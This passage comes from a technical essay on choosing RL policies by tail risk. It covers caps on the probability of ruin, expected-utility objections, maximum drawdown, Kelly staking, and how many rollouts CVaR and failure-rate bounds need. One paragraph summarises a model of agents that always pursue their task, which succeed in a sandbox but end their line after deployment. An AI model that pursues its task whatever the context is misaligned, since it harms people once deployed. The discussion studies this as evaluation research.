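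Where the ruin threshold is set matters even more. If A's owner can absorb a loss of 50 and only a negative total over 100 rollouts would be ruinous, ruin would take at least 17 failures, which has practically no chance of happening. But a tiny chance of an overall loss isn't enough to justify a gamble. The economics article *Risk and Uncertainty* criticizes people who refuse a bet once but accept a long series of it because the series makes a loss unlikely. A long series also makes larger losses possible, and the probability of a loss doesn't show how large the loss could be.

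### A cap on the chance of ruin

Evaluators usually apply this measure as a chance constraint, taking the policy with the highest mean among those whose probability of ruin is at most ε. The approach goes back to A. D. Roy's safety-first rule of 1952. *Roy's Safety-First Portfolio Principle in Financial Risk Management of Disastrous Events* (Chiu, Wong and Li, 2012) describes his original version, which minimizes the probability of disaster while requiring that expected wealth not fall below the disaster level. Roy's version can't separate B from C, since neither is ever ruined, but the chance constraint can, because it chooses by mean among the policies that pass.

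With ε at 0.1% per rollout and ruin below −10, this rule picks C, whereas the 5% CVaR picks B.

Moving the line changes the choice, even with ε still at 0.1%.

| Ruin means a return below | Policies that pass | Selected |
|---|---|---|
| −60 | A, B, C | A |
| −10 | B, C | C |
| 5 | B | B |
| 8.5 | none | none |

A physical or legal threshold, such as a fall or a bankruptcy, gives the evaluator a reason to define ruin at a particular point. Where returns worsen gradually, any cutoff for ruin is partly arbitrary. CVaR does not need a cutoff, although it still requires a tail level.

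The cap also ignores how bad ruin is, just as VaR does. Of the four policies that tie under the 5% CVaR, a cap of 0.1% would reject the one with a 1% chance of −50 and accept the one with a 0.01% chance of −5,990. But it would correctly treat the policy that returns −2 in one run in twenty as free of ruin. *Comparing downside risk measures for heavy tailed distributions* describes measures from the 1970s that account for severity, which Roy's rule left out, by weighting each result below a target by the size of its shortfall. CVaR does this too, with its own VaR as the target.

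### The expected-utility objection

Expected-utility theory holds that a consistent decision-maker ranks options by their average utility, a measure of how much the decision-maker values each outcome. On this view, a selection rule doesn't need to single out disasters, because the mean return already falls by the right amount if a ruinous run's return fully reflects how bad it is.

Suppose the −50 covers A's broken shelf but leaves out an injured worker. Subtracting an extra k points for each failure lowers A's mean to 9.4 − 0.01k, which is below C's mean when k exceeds 40 and below B's when k exceeds 90. An evaluator who thinks the injury deserves an extra penalty of more than 40 points will choose C by the mean alone, while one who thinks it deserves less has no reason to reject A, even if its failures look alarming.

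Uesato and colleagues give an example from self-driving cars. If a company decides that one at-fault accident outweighs 100 million miles without one, any policy that causes accidents more often than once per 100 million miles has a negative expected return, so the mean is enough to show that the company shouldn't deploy it.

Arzac also argues that a fixed cap is inconsistent. If ε is 0.1%, no increase in the mean can compensate for a risk of 0.11%. Such a cap violates two axioms of expected utility, continuity and independence. Continuity requires, roughly, that a small enough chance of a bad outcome can always be worth taking for a large enough gain. Independence requires that a preference between two options still hold when each is mixed in the same proportion with a third.

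According to Arzac, an investor who accepts the axioms and cares only about the mean and the probability of ruin must rank options by the mean minus a fixed penalty for ruin. The penalty is the same however far the outcome falls below the ruin threshold, so unless the returns themselves reflect severity, this ranking ignores it, as the cap does.

Capping the probability of ruin and putting a fixed charge on ruin often lead to the same choice. *Maximizing Utility of Consumption Subject to a Constraint* (2012) proves this for an investor deciding how much to spend and how to invest over a lifetime. If a plan is best under some fixed charge and its probability of ruin exactly equals the cap, no other plan within the cap does better. But a matching charge doesn't always exist. Arzac gives an example with three portfolios, whose chances of ruin are 35%, 55% and 75% and whose mean outcomes are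 0.89, 0.97 and 1.12. Under a cap of 55%, the middle one is the best of the three. A coin toss between the other two also has a 55% chance of ruin but a higher mean, 1.005, so no charge would make the middle portfolio the best.

Arzac recommends calculating the best choice at every level of ε and then deciding how much extra risk a higher mean is worth. For a dozen finished policies, the evaluator can list each one's mean and probability of ruin. Choosing C over A lowers the mean by 0.4 points to avoid a 1% chance of ruin, which implies a penalty of at least 40 points per ruin beyond its effect on the mean.

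### Replies to the objection

One reply is that people disagree about how large the penalty for a catastrophe should be. This doesn't affect the choice between A and C if everyone sets the extra penalty above 40 points. But if A failed once in a million runs and kept the same 0.4-point advantage in its mean, the break-even penalty would be 400,000 points, and reasonable estimates might fall on either side. A cap on the probability of catastrophe, ε, lets people who disagree about the penalty agree on a selection rule. But each choice of ε still implies a range of penalties, and the cap helps less if the same people disagree about ε.

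Another reply is that a per-rollout mean counts future returns that ruin would prevent. Suppose A's owner plans 100 rollouts, but the first failure ends the deployment. The expected number of rollouts is then 63.4, and A's expected total is 596 points, compared with 940 if the per-rollout mean is multiplied by 100. B's total is 850 and C's is 900, so A drops from first place to last. C has a higher expected total than A even when the owner plans as few as ten rollouts.

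*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a mathematical model of agents that developers copy according to their performance. An agent that always pursues its task has the most copies in a sandbox, a test environment where pursuing the task is never unacceptable. After deployment, a situation where it is unacceptable arises with probability ρ per generation, and the first one ends the agent's line of copies, on average after 1/ρ generations.

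Someone who accepts expected utility can answer by averaging the total return of the whole deployment instead of the return of one rollout. That average includes the future return lost when a failure ends the deployment, so it needs no separate cap on the probability of ruin. The reply therefore refutes ranking by the per-rollout mean, but not expected utility. To calculate the average over the whole deployment, the evaluator needs to know how long the deployment will last and which failures would end it.

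A correct penalty for failure affects the estimated mean only if failures occur in testing. If a test of A happens to contain no failures, A's observed mean is 10 whether a failure loses 60 points or six million. Uesato and colleagues point out that being reasonably confident that a failure rate is below ε takes at least 1/ε episodes, which in the self-driving example means at least 100 million miles of test driving.

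A cap on the probability of ruin works just as badly when a policy has had no failures in testing. Policy A's observed probability of ruin is zero, so it passes at any cap ε. An upper confidence bound on the failure rate helps with both the cap and expected utility, and an evaluator can calculate it even after no failures. Under a cap, the evaluator compares the bound with ε. Under expected utility, the evaluator multiplies the bound by the loss from a failure and subtracts the result from the mean, which penalizes an unproven policy for failures that the test was too short to rule out.

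## Maximum drawdown

Maximum drawdown measures how far the running total of rewards fell along the way, which the final return doesn't show. The evaluator tracks the running total and the highest value it has reached, including its starting value. The drawdown at any moment is that highest value minus the current total, and the maximum drawdown is the largest drawdown in the record. Smaller values are better, unlike with returns.

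The same four gains can arrive in two different orders:

| Gains | Running total | Drawdown after each step | Maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3, +3, −2, −2 (clustered) | 3, 6, 4, 2 | 0, 0, 2, 4 | 4 |
| +3, −2, +3, −2 (alternating) | 3, 1, 4, 2 | 0, 2, 0, 2 | 2 |

Both sequences end at +2, and their gains have the same mean, standard deviation and CVaR. Only a criterion that depends on the order of the gains can distinguish them, so the evaluator has to log the running total throughout each rollout, not just its final value.

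Investment funds usually state a drawdown as a percentage of the peak. Harding, Nakou and Nejjar explain in *The Pros and Cons of “Drawdown” as a Statistical Measure of Risk* that US rules require managed futures advisers to disclose their worst peak-to-valley fall in month-end value. Drawdown is better measured as a percentage when a policy's stakes grow with its wealth, and in points when they stay the same size.

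### Conditional drawdown-at-risk

Maximum drawdown depends on one moment in the record. Chekhlov, Uryasev and Zabarankin, in *Drawdown measure in portfolio optimization*, average the worst drawdowns instead. For a single record, their conditional drawdown, or conditional drawdown-at-risk (CDaR), is found by computing the drawdown after each step and averaging the worst α share of these values. At α = 50% it is 3 for the clustered sequence and 2 for the alternating one. At α = 100% it is the average drawdown, and as α shrinks it approaches the maximum.

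CDaR also reflects how long a policy stays below its peak. Suppose the only drawdown in one 100-step record is 10 points and lasts one step, while another record of the same length stays 8 points below its peak for 50 steps. The second record is better by maximum drawdown, 8 against 10, but the first is better by 5% CDaR, because its five worst drawdowns average 2, against 8 for the second.

Each rollout has its own maximum drawdown, so an evaluator with many rollouts has to combine them. Papanicolaou, Goldberg and Mahmoud (2023), in *Minimum Drawdown Portfolios*, describe conditional expected drawdown, which is the average of the largest maximum drawdowns, or the CVaR of maximum drawdown across rollouts. They regard CDaR as smoothing out drawdowns and conditional expected drawdown as purely measuring extreme risk. If a policy falls 60 points in one rollout out of 100 and barely falls in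 the others, its conditional expected drawdown over the worst 1% of rollouts is 60, however quickly the bad rollout recovers.

### When the path matters

The maximum drawdown is the largest loss anyone could have made by joining at one point in the record and leaving at a later one. In the clustered sequence, an owner who joined after the second step would have needed a reserve of 4 points, while one who joined at the start would have needed none, because the total never fell below zero.

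Drawdown is the right measure when past gains don't protect against later losses, for example because the owner pays out profits as they arrive or because a lender sets the loss limit relative to the peak. It also suits an owner who can't choose when to start. *On a Convex Measure of Drawdown Risk* (2014) gives another reason to use it, which is that a large drawdown may force an investor to sell at the bottom and miss the recovery. If the owner starts with a fixed reserve and keeps every gain in it, ruin means falling below a fixed level, and the probability of ruin is the right measure.

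Past gains also don't help a service with a queue. Let each hour's gain be the number of jobs the policy could process minus the number that arrived. The backlog grows in hours with a negative gain and shrinks in hours with a positive one, but it can't fall below zero because spare capacity is lost. It therefore always equals the current drawdown. The backlog reaches four jobs under the clustered sequence and never exceeds two under the alternating one. The final total of +2 is only the amount by which capacity exceeded demand overall.

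The final return is enough to compare policies when nobody can be harmed or forced to stop before the end, as in a simulated game scored on total points. It is also enough when the only reward comes at the end, as when a language model's answer receives a single grade, because the return doesn't change before then.

The order of returns across independent rollouts of a fixed policy is random. The return distribution and the number of rollouts determine how large the drawdowns are likely to be, so the evaluator can shuffle the observed returns many times and average the maximum drawdown instead of relying on one order. Policies B and C have a maximum drawdown of zero across rollouts because their returns are never negative. Policy A's maximum drawdown is at least 50 if any of its rollouts fails.

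A policy that does nothing also has a drawdown of zero, so choosing the policy with the smallest drawdown is a poor rule on its own. The evaluator can cap drawdown and choose the policy with the best mean among those that pass, which is C here. Fund analysts often instead use the Calmar ratio, which CFA Institute's *Sculpting Investment Portfolios* (2013) defines as the compound annual growth rate divided by the maximum drawdown over the same period.

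### Longer records have larger drawdowns

Like the worst observed return, the maximum drawdown can only get worse as a record grows. How fast it grows depends on the policy's average gain. *On the maximum drawdown of a Brownian motion* (Magdon-Ismail, Atiya and colleagues, 2004) derives the rate for a running total that moves continuously. Changes in the total over separate periods are independent and normally distributed, with an average gain of μ (the drift) and a variance of σ² per unit of time. Over a long record of length T, the expected maximum drawdown grows with the logarithm of T if the drift is positive, with the square root of T if it is zero, and in proportion to T if it is negative.

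The table applies the long-record formulas to a total with a standard deviation of 10 points over one hour.

| Length of record | Drift +2 per hour | Zero drift | Drift −2 per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | 124 | 396 | 2,050 |
| 10,000 hours | 182 | 1,253 | 20,050 |
| 100,000 hours | 239 | 3,963 | 200,050 |

When the drift is negative, the total keeps falling from an early peak, so the drawdown is roughly the accumulated loss. When the drift is zero, the total wanders, and the distance it covers grows with the square root of time. *Drawdowns of diffusions* (2024) gives a formula for the waiting time in this case. The formula implies that the average wait for a first drawdown of size h is h²/σ², so a drawdown twice as large takes four times as long to appear on average.

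With a positive drift, the total keeps reaching new peaks, and each new peak is a fresh start from which a large fall may or may not follow. Bermin and Holm (2025), in *Limiting Distribution of the Maximum Drawdown for Brownian Motion with Positive*, drift, show that the drawdown at a random moment far into the record has an exponential distribution with mean R = σ²/(2μ). Each further R points of depth makes a fall about 2.7 times rarer, so a record has to be about 2.7 times as long for its expected maximum to rise by R. For long records, their result is

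expected maximum drawdown ≈ R × (ln(μT/R) + 0.577).

In the table, R is 25, and each tenfold increase in length adds about 58 points. Bermin and Holm also calculate that, for an asset resembling the S&P 500 stock index, the largest fall has a 90% probability of staying below about 52% over 10 years and about 70.5% over 100 years.

Ranking policies by raw maximum drawdown penalizes those with longer records, just as ranking by worst observed return does. Harding and colleagues call this perverse for fund managers, because surviving longer is evidence of competence.

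The measured drawdown also depends on how often the evaluator checks the total. Checking the alternating sequence only after every second step gives 0, 1 and 2, with no drawdown, while the clustered sequence still shows its fall of 4. Less frequent checks can only miss peaks and troughs, so a monthly record never shows a larger drawdown than a daily record of the same policy. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) applies CVaR to the drawdowns of training curves and advises comparing them only when the evaluation frequency is the same.

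Maximum drawdowns from records of different lengths or measurement frequencies are not directly comparable. The simplest remedy is to reduce both records to the coarser frequency, cut the longer one into pieces as long as the shorter one, and average the maximum drawdowns of the pieces. The Calmar ratio needs the same treatment because its denominator, the maximum drawdown, grows with the length of the record. *Maximum Drawdown* (Magdon-Ismail and Atiya, 2004) proposes scaling laws that adjust such ratios for length.

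Maximum drawdown is still noisy when the records are matched. Bermin and Holm prove that over long records with positive drift, it approaches a distribution with a standard deviation of about 1.28 × R, regardless of the record's length. That is 32 points in the table's example, more than half the effect of a tenfold difference in length. Harding and colleagues warn that of two investments with the same volatility, the one with the higher expected return has a considerable chance of showing the larger maximum drawdown. They prefer to estimate the underlying process and use it to calculate the drawdown at a stated probability, such as 95%.

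That calculation is accurate only if the model of the process is. Policy A has a mean of 9.4 and a variance of about 35.6 per rollout, so R is about 1.9, and the formula gives an expected maximum drawdown of about 17 over 1,000 rollouts. The actual maximum drawdown is at least 50 in almost every such series, because a single failure loses 50 points. The formula describes large falls that build up from many small losses, but A's large falls come from one rare event.

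### Choosing a stake by drawdown

Betting policies show how a drawdown criterion works in practice, because the size of the stake controls both how fast wealth grows and how far it falls. Thorp (2006), in *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack, Sports Betting, and the Stock Market*, considers a coin that wins 53% of the time and pays even money. Betting everything on each toss maximizes expected wealth, but the bettor eventually loses a toss and has nothing left. The Kelly stake is the fraction of current wealth that maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth, and therefore long-run growth. For this coin it is 6%, and a bettor who regularly stakes more than about 12% loses nearly everything in the long run, although every bet is favorable.

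Thorp also treats the continuous case. Let an asset have an expected return m and a standard deviation s per year, with cash earning nothing. A policy that keeps a fraction f of its wealth in the asset has a growth rate of

g = fm − f²s²/2,

which is highest at f = m/s², the Kelly stake. Staking c times as much gives c(2 − c) of the maximum growth, so half the Kelly stake (c = 0.5) keeps 75% of it.

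The logarithm of wealth then follows the same model as the running totals above, with drift μ = g and variance σ² = f²s². In that model, the chance of ever falling h below the starting point is e^(−2μh/σ²). Falling to a share x of the starting wealth means h = −ln x, and substituting g and f gives

chance of ever falling to x = x^(2/c − 1).

At the full Kelly stake the exponent is 1, so the chance of ever falling to half the starting wealth is 50%. At half that stake the exponent is 3 and the chance is 0.5³ = 12.5%.

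That is a probability of ruin, because it concerns a fixed line. But the expected maximum drawdown from a peak grows without limit, so every one of these policies will eventually fall to half its peak wealth, and a smaller stake only delays the loss. The average wait for a first fall of h from a peak is (R/μ) × (e^(h/R) − h/R − 1), which approaches the h²/σ² given above as the drift approaches zero. A 50% fall corresponds to h = ln 2.

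The table uses m = 25% and s = 50%, so the Kelly stake is exactly the whole of the policy's wealth.

| Share of Kelly stake | Growth per year | Chance of ever falling to half the starting wealth | Average wait for a 50% fall from a peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5.5% | 0.8% | 319 years |
| 0.5 | 9.4% | 12.5% | 17.5 years |
| 0.75 | 11.7% | 31% | 5.2 years |
| 1 | 12.5% | 50% | 2.5 years |
| 1.5 | 9.4% | 79% | 0.9 years |
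| 2 | 0% | 100% | 0.5 years |

Ranking by expected wealth would choose the largest stake in the table, which produces no long-run growth. Ranking by growth chooses the full Kelly stake. If the owner requires an average of at least ten years before the first 50% fall from a peak, only the quarter and half stakes pass, and the half stake has the higher growth. With a requirement of five years, the three-quarter stake would also pass. Stakes above the Kelly stake are never worth choosing for growth or drawdown, since 1.5 times the Kelly stake grows wealth no faster than half of it and leads to a 50% fall much sooner.

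Thorp's figures for a coin that wins 51% of the time can be used to check the formulas without the continuous approximation. The Kelly stake is 2% of wealth and gives a growth of 0.000200 per toss, while a 1% stake gives 0.000150, or 75% as much. By his formula for repeated tosses, the chance of ever falling to half of starting wealth is almost exactly 50% at the 2% stake and 12.5% at the 1% stake. Thorp notes that earlier versions of his chapter omitted a factor of two from the exponent, an error that would change these chances to 71% and 35%.

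The continuous model also assumes that prices never jump, that the policy can adjust its stake at every instant, and that trading costs and taxes are zero. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, a US stock index, fell 22.6% in one day in October 1987. An investor holding twice their wealth in the index would have lost about 45% that day before they could adjust. Thorp calculates that a sudden fall of 23% raises such an investor's ratio of holdings to wealth from 2 to 2.85.

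The model's other weak point is its assumption that m and s are known. If the true m is half the estimate, the estimated Kelly stake is twice the correct one. Growth is then zero, and wealth is certain to fall to half its starting value at some point. Half the estimated stake is then the true Kelly stake, which has a 50% chance of such a fall instead of the predicted 12.5%. Thorp recommends staking less than the estimated Kelly fraction because he thinks overestimates are more likely than underestimates in the stock market.

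## How many rollouts a tail estimate needs

An evaluator who doesn't know a policy's return distribution has to estimate its tail from test runs. The usual plug-in estimate of CVaR averages the worst αn of n returns. With 200 rollouts and α = 5%, it averages ten returns and uses the other 190 only to determine where the tail begins.

### The error of the plug-in estimate

With 100 rollouts of A, the tail contains five returns. Each failure in the tail replaces a 10 with a −50 and lowers the average by 12 points, so the estimate can take only a few widely spaced values.

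| Failures in 100 rollouts of A | Probability | Observed mean | Estimated 5% CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 37% | 9.4 | −2 |
| 2 | 18% | 8.8 | −14 |
| 3 | 6% | 8.2 | −26 |
| 4 or more | 2% | 7.6 or less | −38 or less |

A's true mean is 9.4 and its true CVaR is −2, so the middle of the table is right, but only 37% of batches land there. For large samples, the typical error is

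standard error of CVaR ≈ standard deviation of (q − R)+ / (α√n),

where q is the VaR and (q − R)+ is the shortfall below it. A's shortfall is 60 in 1% of rollouts and zero in the rest, which gives a standard deviation of 5.97. With 100 rollouts, the error is 5.97 / (0.05 × 10) ≈ 12, against 0.6 for the mean. The ratio is 20, or 1/α. Reducing the standard error to one point takes about 14,300 rollouts for the CVaR and 36 for the mean.

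The formula follows from the Rockafellar–Uryasev maximization. At a fixed cutoff q, the score is the average of q − (q − R)+/α, so its error is the error of an average shortfall divided by α. The evaluator also has to estimate q, but the expression peaks at the correct q, so a small mistake barely changes the result. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for distributions with no lump of probability at the VaR. Under ordinary conditions, the extra error from estimating the cutoff shrinks roughly as 1/n, much faster than the 1/√n of the main term. Policy A has a lump at its VaR, but the formula still works because the estimated cutoff is exactly 10 in almost every batch.

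Policy A's tail estimate is unusually noisy relative to its mean because all the variation in its returns comes from the tail. For normally distributed returns, the standard error of the 5% CVaR is about 2.5 times that of the mean, so estimating the CVaR equally precisely takes about six times as many rollouts. At α = 1% it takes about 21 times as many. For policy C, the worst five returns out of 100 are practically always zeros, so the estimated CVaR is exact, while the estimated mean has a standard error of 0.9.

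The plug-in estimate also tends to be slightly too high, because the maximization picks the cutoff that scores best on the observed rollouts. With 20 normally distributed returns, the 5% tail is the worst return, which is on average 1.87 standard deviations below the mean, while the true CVaR is 2.06 below. With 200 rollouts, the gap shrinks to about 0.02 standard deviations, which is small compared with the random error.

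### Bounds for returns with known limits

The large-sample formula needs the standard deviation of the shortfall, which is estimated as zero after a batch with no failures. Concentration bounds avoid this problem. They limit the probability that an estimate misses the true value by more than some ε, for every distribution that satisfies a stated assumption.

The simplest assumption is that the evaluator knows the lowest and highest possible return. Let b be half the distance between them. *Distribution oblivious, risk-aware algorithms for multi-armed bandits with unbounded rewards* (2019) gives a bound with explicit constants, which for returns reads

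P(estimate is too high by ε or more) ≤ 3 exp( −αn (ε/b)² / (9 + 1.6 ε/b) ).

The error bound depends on the number of rollouts n only through αn, the number of rollouts in the tail, so halving α doubles the rollouts needed. The required number grows at the same rate under the large-sample formula. At most a share α of rollouts has any shortfall, and no shortfall exceeds 2b, so the variance of the shortfall is at most α(2b)². Dividing its standard deviation by α√n gives a standard error of at most 2b/√(αn).

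Suppose the evaluator wants 95% confidence that A's estimated CVaR isn't 10 points too high, which would put it level with B's 8. A's returns lie between −50 and 10, so b is 30 and the bound requires about 7,000 rollouts. For the same error at α = 1%, it requires about 35,000. Someone who knew A's distribution could calculate that 299 rollouts are enough, because the estimate would then reach 8 only if no rollout failed, which has a 5% chance. The bound is much larger because it has to hold for every distribution between −50 and 10, including many whose CVaR is harder to estimate than A's.

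*Large deviations bounds for estimating conditional value-at-risk* (Brown, 2007) proved the first bounds of this kind, for bounded variables. *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (Mhammedi, Guedj and Williamson, 2020) notes that one of Brown's two bounds depends on α more heavily than necessary, and that Wang and Gao obtained the correct dependence in 2010. Brown's proof also requires a continuous distribution, which would exclude all three example policies and any test with graded scores. *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* (2023) gives a shorter proof that covers continuous, discrete and mixed returns. It adds that some later proofs, including Wang and Gao's, seem to rely on continuity without stating it.

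A bound that needs n to grow faster as α shrinks can still be the better choice for a given test. The bounds in Thomas and Learned-Miller's *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk* (2019) widen in proportion to 1/α, compared with 1/√α for Brown's, yet they were significantly tighter in most of the paper's experiments. They also require the distribution to be bounded on only one side.

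The original paper stated that its upper bound on the CVaR of losses did not depend on the largest possible loss. *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata* (Thomas, 2020) corrects this, stating that the bound depends on the largest possible loss but not the smallest. To guarantee that a policy's CVaR of returns is at least some value, an evaluator must therefore supply a lower limit on the policy's returns. A looser limit requires more rollouts. If the evaluator of A can only rule out returns below −500, instead of −50, the 2019 bound calls for about 480,000 rollouts instead of 7,000, even though A itself hasn't changed.

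### Returns without known limits

Many returns have no obvious lower bound. A trading policy's losses can grow with the size of its positions, and a robot's damage can depend on what it hits. A distribution is heavy-tailed when extreme results are far more frequent than under a normal distribution, and some heavy-tailed distributions have infinite variance.

No number of rollouts is enough without some assumption about the tail. A policy that returns 10 except for a one-in-100,000 chance of losing ten million has a 5% CVaR of about −1,990. A thousand rollouts of it contain no failure 99% of the time, and their returns are then identical to those of a policy that always returns 10. Increasing the loss lowers the CVaR without limit but makes the failure no easier to find. *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (Kolla, Prashanth and colleagues, 2018) points out that the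 mean has the same problem.

VaR is an exception, because it doesn't depend on how bad the worst returns are. Kolla and colleagues give an interval for VaR that uses only the observed quantiles and needs no assumption about the tail. Even so, at α = 5% and 95% confidence, their interval needs more than about 2,950 rollouts to have a finite lower end.

Knowing a limit on the average loss isn't enough to determine how many rollouts a CVaR estimate needs either. Suppose the evaluator knows only that a policy's average shortfall below 10 is at most 0.6 points. The four policies that tied at a 5% CVaR of −2 all meet this limit, including the one that loses 6,000 points in 0.01% of its rollouts. However long a clean record is, some policy with a CVaR of −2 would probably have produced it.

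A limit on the average squared shortfall is enough to bound how much rare failures can lower the CVaR. For A, this average is 0.01 × 60² = 36. If the limit is 36, a policy that fails once in 10,000 rollouts can lose at most 600 points per failure, since 0.0001 × 600² = 36. Such failures lower its CVaR by at most 1.2 points, compared with 12 for A's. In general, if the limit is M, a failure with probability 1/n can lower the CVaR by as much as √(M/n)/α, and about 37% of batches of n rollouts miss such a failure. To keep the missed reduction in CVaR below ε, n has to be about M/(αε)², so n grows as 1/α² instead of 1/α.

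The p-th moment of a quantity is the average of its p-th power. The same argument works for any p above 1, but n then grows as (1/(αε))^(p/(p − 1)), which gets steeper as p approaches 1.

| What the evaluator can assume | Growth of n as α shrinks | Growth of n as ε shrinks |
|---|---|---|
| Known lowest and highest return | 1/α | 1/ε² |
| A limit on the second moment | 1/α² | 1/ε² |
| A limit on the moment of order 1.5 | 1/α³ | 1/ε³ |
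| A limit on the average only | no bound | no bound |

*Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation* (Prashanth, Jagannathan and Kolla, 2019) proves bounds with these rates for heavy-tailed distributions that are continuous and have no flat stretches. *Learning with CVaR-based feedback under potentially heavy tails* (Holland and Haress, 2020) reaches the 1/α² rate by assuming that the variance is finite and that the distribution is neither too steep nor too flat, a condition that applies only near the VaR. Its method uses half the rollouts to locate the VaR and the other half to average the tail. At α = 5%, its 95% guarantee requires at least about 860 rollouts in total.

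The conditions near the VaR greatly reduce the number of rollouts needed. Holland and Haress compare their result with a 2019 bound by Kagrecha and colleagues that assumes only a finite second moment, and for which n grows as 1/(α³ε⁴). For A, with an error of 10 points, a 5% tail and 95% confidence, that bound requires about three million rollouts.

These numbers of rollouts are sufficient, but a distribution may need far fewer. Prashanth and colleagues also give a bound for light-tailed distributions, in which n again grows as 1/α² for small errors. For normally distributed returns, however, the large-sample formula implies that reducing α from 5% to 1% multiplies the rollouts needed by about 3.5, rather than the 25 implied by 1/α².

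### Estimators that discard extremes

The heavy-tail guarantees usually apply to a modified estimator, because one extreme value can dominate a plain average. Prashanth and colleagues drop values beyond a cutoff that rises as the test proceeds. Holland and Haress suggest several robust averages, including the median of means, which splits the data into groups, averages each group and takes the median of the averages.

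The rising cutoff and the median of means can both remove the failures that the test is supposed to find. If the cutoff is calculated from A's true second moment at 95% confidence, it discards a −50 in any of the first 60 rollouts. In 67% of batches of 100, no failure occurs after rollout 60, so the estimate includes none. With five groups of 20 rollouts, the median of means shows no shortfall unless at least three groups contain a failure, so it misses A's failures in 95% of batches. The plain plug-in estimate misses them in 37%.

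The guarantees allow a large error at such small sample sizes, so this doesn't contradict them. But an evaluator looking for rare disasters should check what a robust estimator discards before relying on it.

### What the 2026 work adds

Mulumudi and colleagues prove error bounds that require only a limit on the moments, not a continuous distribution. They also prove a matching lower limit on the error: if the evaluator knows only the moment limit, no rule for choosing among candidates can improve on these rates by more than a constant factor. A better estimator therefore wouldn't remove the 1/α² in the table. To need fewer rollouts, an evaluator has to know something more about the policies, such as a worst possible return.

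They also construct two candidates with heavy-tailed returns, one truly better than the other, for which adding or removing a single observation can reverse the choice. The probability that one observation can do this falls only slowly as n grows, at a rate that depends on how heavy the tail is.

The choice between A and B is just as fragile at ordinary test sizes. B's estimated 5% CVaR is 8. After 100 rollouts, A's is 10 with no failures and −2 with one, so the evaluator chooses A if there are no failures and B if there is one. Changing one rollout could therefore reverse the choice in the 74% of batches with zero or one failure. If the evaluator compares means instead, A loses only when it has three or more failures, so one rollout could reverse the choice in about 25% of batches, those with two or three failures.

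If rollouts depend on each other but the dependence fades quickly with time, the effective number of rollouts is smaller by a factor of about log n. If a share of the records is wrong, collecting more rollouts can't remove all of the error. With 1% of records corrupted and a limit of 36 on the second moment, the remaining error is on the order of √(36 × 0.01)/0.05 = 12 points, which equals the full effect of A's failures on its CVaR. A logging fault in 1% of runs could produce every −50 in the data or hide every −50 that occurred.

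### What a clean record supports

A tail estimate most often goes wrong because the test contains no failures, which happens in 37% of A's batches of 100 rollouts. A's observed mean is then 10, against about 8.5 for B and 9 for C. A also has the highest worst return and the highest estimated CVaR (10, against 8 for B and 0 for C). It passes any cap on ruin, so it wins under that rule too. C can still beat A on the mean if more than 55 of C's 100 rollouts return 18, which happens about 14% of the time.

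Switching from the mean to a tail criterion therefore does not keep a clean record from misleading the evaluator. It can even make the evaluator's beliefs less accurate, because the observed mean is off by 0.6 points and the estimated CVaR is off by 12.

The evaluator can still calculate how high the failure rate might be. A policy with failure rate p produces n clean rollouts with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper confidence bound, p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is close to 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

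The last column of the table applies the bound to a policy that returns 10 except when it fails and −50 when it does.

| Clean rollouts | Upper bound on failure rate | Lowest 5% CVaR within the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | −50 |
| 50 | 5.8% | −50 |
| 100 | 3.0% | −25 |
| 300 | 1.0% | −1.9 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 8.8 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 9.9 |

Supporting a 0.1% cap on the probability of ruin therefore takes about 3,000 clean rollouts, or about 4,700 if one rollout fails. Keeping the risk over 100 rollouts below 1% requires a limit of 0.01% per rollout, which takes about 30,000 clean rollouts to support. For the CVaR, about 1,800 clean rollouts are enough to show that the policy in the table is at least as good as B's 8. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* describes 50 hardware rollouts per policy. Even if all 50 succeeded, the results would be consistent with a failure rate of almost 6%.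 Uesato and colleagues recorded 500,000 clean episodes for 36 of the humanoid agents they tested, which rules out only failure rates above about one in 167,000.

General CVaR bounds also tighten when every rollout has zero loss, but they need more rollouts than the rule of three. The bound by Mhammedi and colleagues depends on the observed tail loss, and when that is zero, the remaining error shrinks as 1/(αn) instead of 1/√(αn). For a single policy with losses between 0 and 1 and α = 5%, the bound is still above 1 after 100 zero-loss rollouts, so it is uninformative. It needs about 1,200 zero-loss rollouts to match the rule of three at 100.

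The rule of three gives an upper bound on how often a policy fails, but not on how badly. The evaluator must get the −50 in the table from another source, such as an engineering analysis of the worst collision or the size of the account the agent can spend. Without that figure, the evaluator can still cap the probability of ruin but can't calculate a CVaR or a corrected mean.

The bound also doesn't rank policies whose records are equally long and equally clean. After 100 clean rollouts each, A, B and C all have an upper bound of 3%. If a ruinous failure would be about equally bad for each, subtracting a penalty for that risk leaves A in front. With a cap of 0.1%, none of the three passes. This is the correct result for such a short test, because it can't distinguish A from a policy that never fails. Telling them apart would take a longer test or knowledge from outside it.

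The calculation assumes independent rollouts under the conditions of deployment. If a policy fails only in certain warehouses, 3,000 failure-free rollouts in one warehouse count as a single observation about warehouses. To show with 95% confidence that at most one warehouse in ten is dangerous, the evaluator needs failure-free tests in 29 warehouses, each long enough to expose a problem. The bound also assumes that the policy was chosen before the test, so it needs a correction if the evaluator uses the test to choose the best of many candidates.

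A team that runs 50 hardware rollouts per policy would have to run its whole test 60 times to reach 3,000. Simulation makes 3,000 rollouts practical for some tasks. For others, the only way to need fewer rollouts is to test more often under the conditions where failures are likely.

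## Estimating rare failures with fewer rollouts

In the earlier wet-floor example, policy A fails in half its runs on wet floors and never on dry ones, yet 98 of every 100 rollouts in an ordinary test are on dry floors. An evaluator who controls the floor can use importance sampling, which means testing on wet floors much more often and then correcting the results for the change.

### Importance sampling

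Let d(x) be the probability of a starting condition x in deployment and t(x) its probability in the test. Each rollout gets the weight

w(x) = d(x) / t(x),

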